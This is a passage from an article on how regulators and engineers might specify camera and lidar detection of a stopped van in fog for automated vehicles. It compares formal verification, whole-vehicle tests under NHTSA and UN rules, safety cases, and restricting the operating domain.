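The specification must refer to the van's real position, which engineers must measure by some means that fog does not affect. Ghalan and colleagues instead measured how far fog moved the steering from the same network's output in clear conditions, which they describe as a reference and "not ground truth". Applied to braking, this method would accept a network that misses the van both in clear air and in fog, since its output doesn't change. The specification also needs a limit on the distance error, which a perception contract can pass on to the controller.

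**Errors over time.** Tracking software often waits for several detections before it reports an object. If it needs three in a row and the specification tolerates five missed frames before them, this adds 0.8 seconds at ten frames per second, or more than 10 m at 47 km/h. The van would then have to be detectable at 38 m, where it is again too faint. At 40 km/h (11 m/s), the whole sequence fits into 29 m, and the difference at that distance is 5.3 grey levels.

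The input set now consists of sequences of pictures, with a limit on how quickly the fog can change along the road.

**Failures shared by sensors.** A lidar could help detect a pale van that a camera misses, because pale surfaces reflect its pulses well. It has more trouble with a dark car whose number plate and reflectors are covered in mud. Fog can make the camera and lidar fail together, so the specification has to directly limit how often both fail at once, and engineers have to measure this in fog.

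The specification must state how dirty or worn a sensor may be, and the vehicle needs a way to check this. A thin film on the lens that cuts contrast by a fifth reduces the van's contrast from 5.3 grey levels to 4.2. To bring it back to 5 at the same distance, visibility would have to be at least 124 m instead of 100 m. In its letter, NHTSA also asks about a December 2024 Tesla update that changed how the car cleans its cameras.

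The specification must state **the probability of each condition**. If visibility were below 124 m in 0.2% of driving hours, a fleet that drives 40,000 hours a day would be outside the specification for 80 of those hours. Weather stations can provide part of this information, but the frequency of pale vans stopped in fog has to come from driving data.

The vehicle must also detect when it leaves the specified range. If its visibility estimate can be 20% too high, it must start its fallback when the estimate drops to about 150 m to ensure that true visibility is still at least 124 m.

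After these additions, the specification looks like this:

| Part | Requirement in this example |
|---|---|
| Speed and grip | At most 40 km/h, with braking of at least 4 m/s² |
| Fog | By day, changing slowly along the road, visibility of at least 124 m |
| Stopped vehicles | At least 13 grey levels of difference from the background when seen up close |
| Sensor condition | Dirt and wear remove at most a fifth of the contrast |
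| Correct output | Three detections in a row within eight frames, starting no later than 29 m away, with a stated limit on distance error |
| Camera and lidar together | A stated limit on how often both fail in the same approach |
| Outside the range | Fallback when estimated visibility drops below 150 m |
| Exposure | Measured share of driving hours in each condition |

The specification also has to limit false detections, because a system that reports a stopped car in every frame would satisfy all the other requirements. At a difference of 5 grey levels, a denser patch of fog may look much like a pale van. Regulators also have to weigh missed detections against false ones. In its November proposal on emergency braking, NHTSA asks for data on false activations and on the dangers of unexpected braking.

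The resulting specification covers one obstacle in one kind of weather at low speed. Most of its entries are not properties of the network, so people disagree about where such requirements belong.

### Where to put the requirement

Ghalan and colleagues plan to extend the formal sets to rain, snow, glare and dust, as well as combinations. They think the difficulty of modelling disturbances limits these methods, since the mathematics can already handle them. Their best argument is that a test campaign always leaves gaps between the densities it tries, while a proof covers every density in the set. Anyone who has the network's weights and the images can repeat the calculation. But each new condition needs its own model, with its own errors, and a longer list of sets would have helped the Zoox robotaxi only if it had included smoke.

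Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, prefers requirements for the whole vehicle. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), he describes objective standards that let a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who heads a research group on safe autonomy, praises the UN rules for a related reason, which is that they do not favour any technology. A test of the whole vehicle also catches errors made after detection, such as when the Waymo car detected flood water but drove on.

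This approach is weak because a test can include only a small number of conditions. According to Ghalan and colleagues, Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner argued in 2018 that vehicle-level testing alone cannot provide the confidence that deployment requires. NHTSA's demand for repeatable tests may narrow the conditions further, since natural fog is never the same twice and few test tracks can produce fog. A rule built from repeatable tests could easily end up covering mostly clear weather. Vehicle-level requirements are still the natural starting point, because the 29 m in the example follows from speed and braking, but they do not replace the other rows of the table.

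Waymo is a prominent user of safety cases, and the UN rules now rely on them too. A safety case can combine proofs, track tests and road data, and it is the only one of these approaches that directly uses how often each condition occurs. Monitoring after launch can also reveal hazards that nobody listed. The main difficulty is collecting enough data. By one calculation that Ghalan and colleagues cite, showing an improvement on a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million km would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 100,000 km a year would need almost 17 years, and its software would change many times in that time. Much of the argument therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, which the manufacturer selects.

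In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation's Stefano Ammirati calls the new rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology. This caution seems right for perception in particular, because a regulator can judge a safety case for fog only if it has some idea of what detection distance to expect.

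Operators can also narrow the design domain, as Waymo did for roads at risk of flooding. This doesn't require a better network, and for many services the loss is small. A robotaxi that stops running in dense fog, for example, inconveniences passengers without endangering them.

However, fog can form during a trip, and a visibility limit only protects people if the car detects when visibility falls below it. According to the UN rules for driver control assistance, published on EUR-Lex, such a system "may not be capable of recognizing certain environmental conditions". That is acceptable because a driver remains in control. A driverless car with a visibility limit of 124 m has to distinguish 124 m from 90 m by itself, using sensors that the fog has already impaired.
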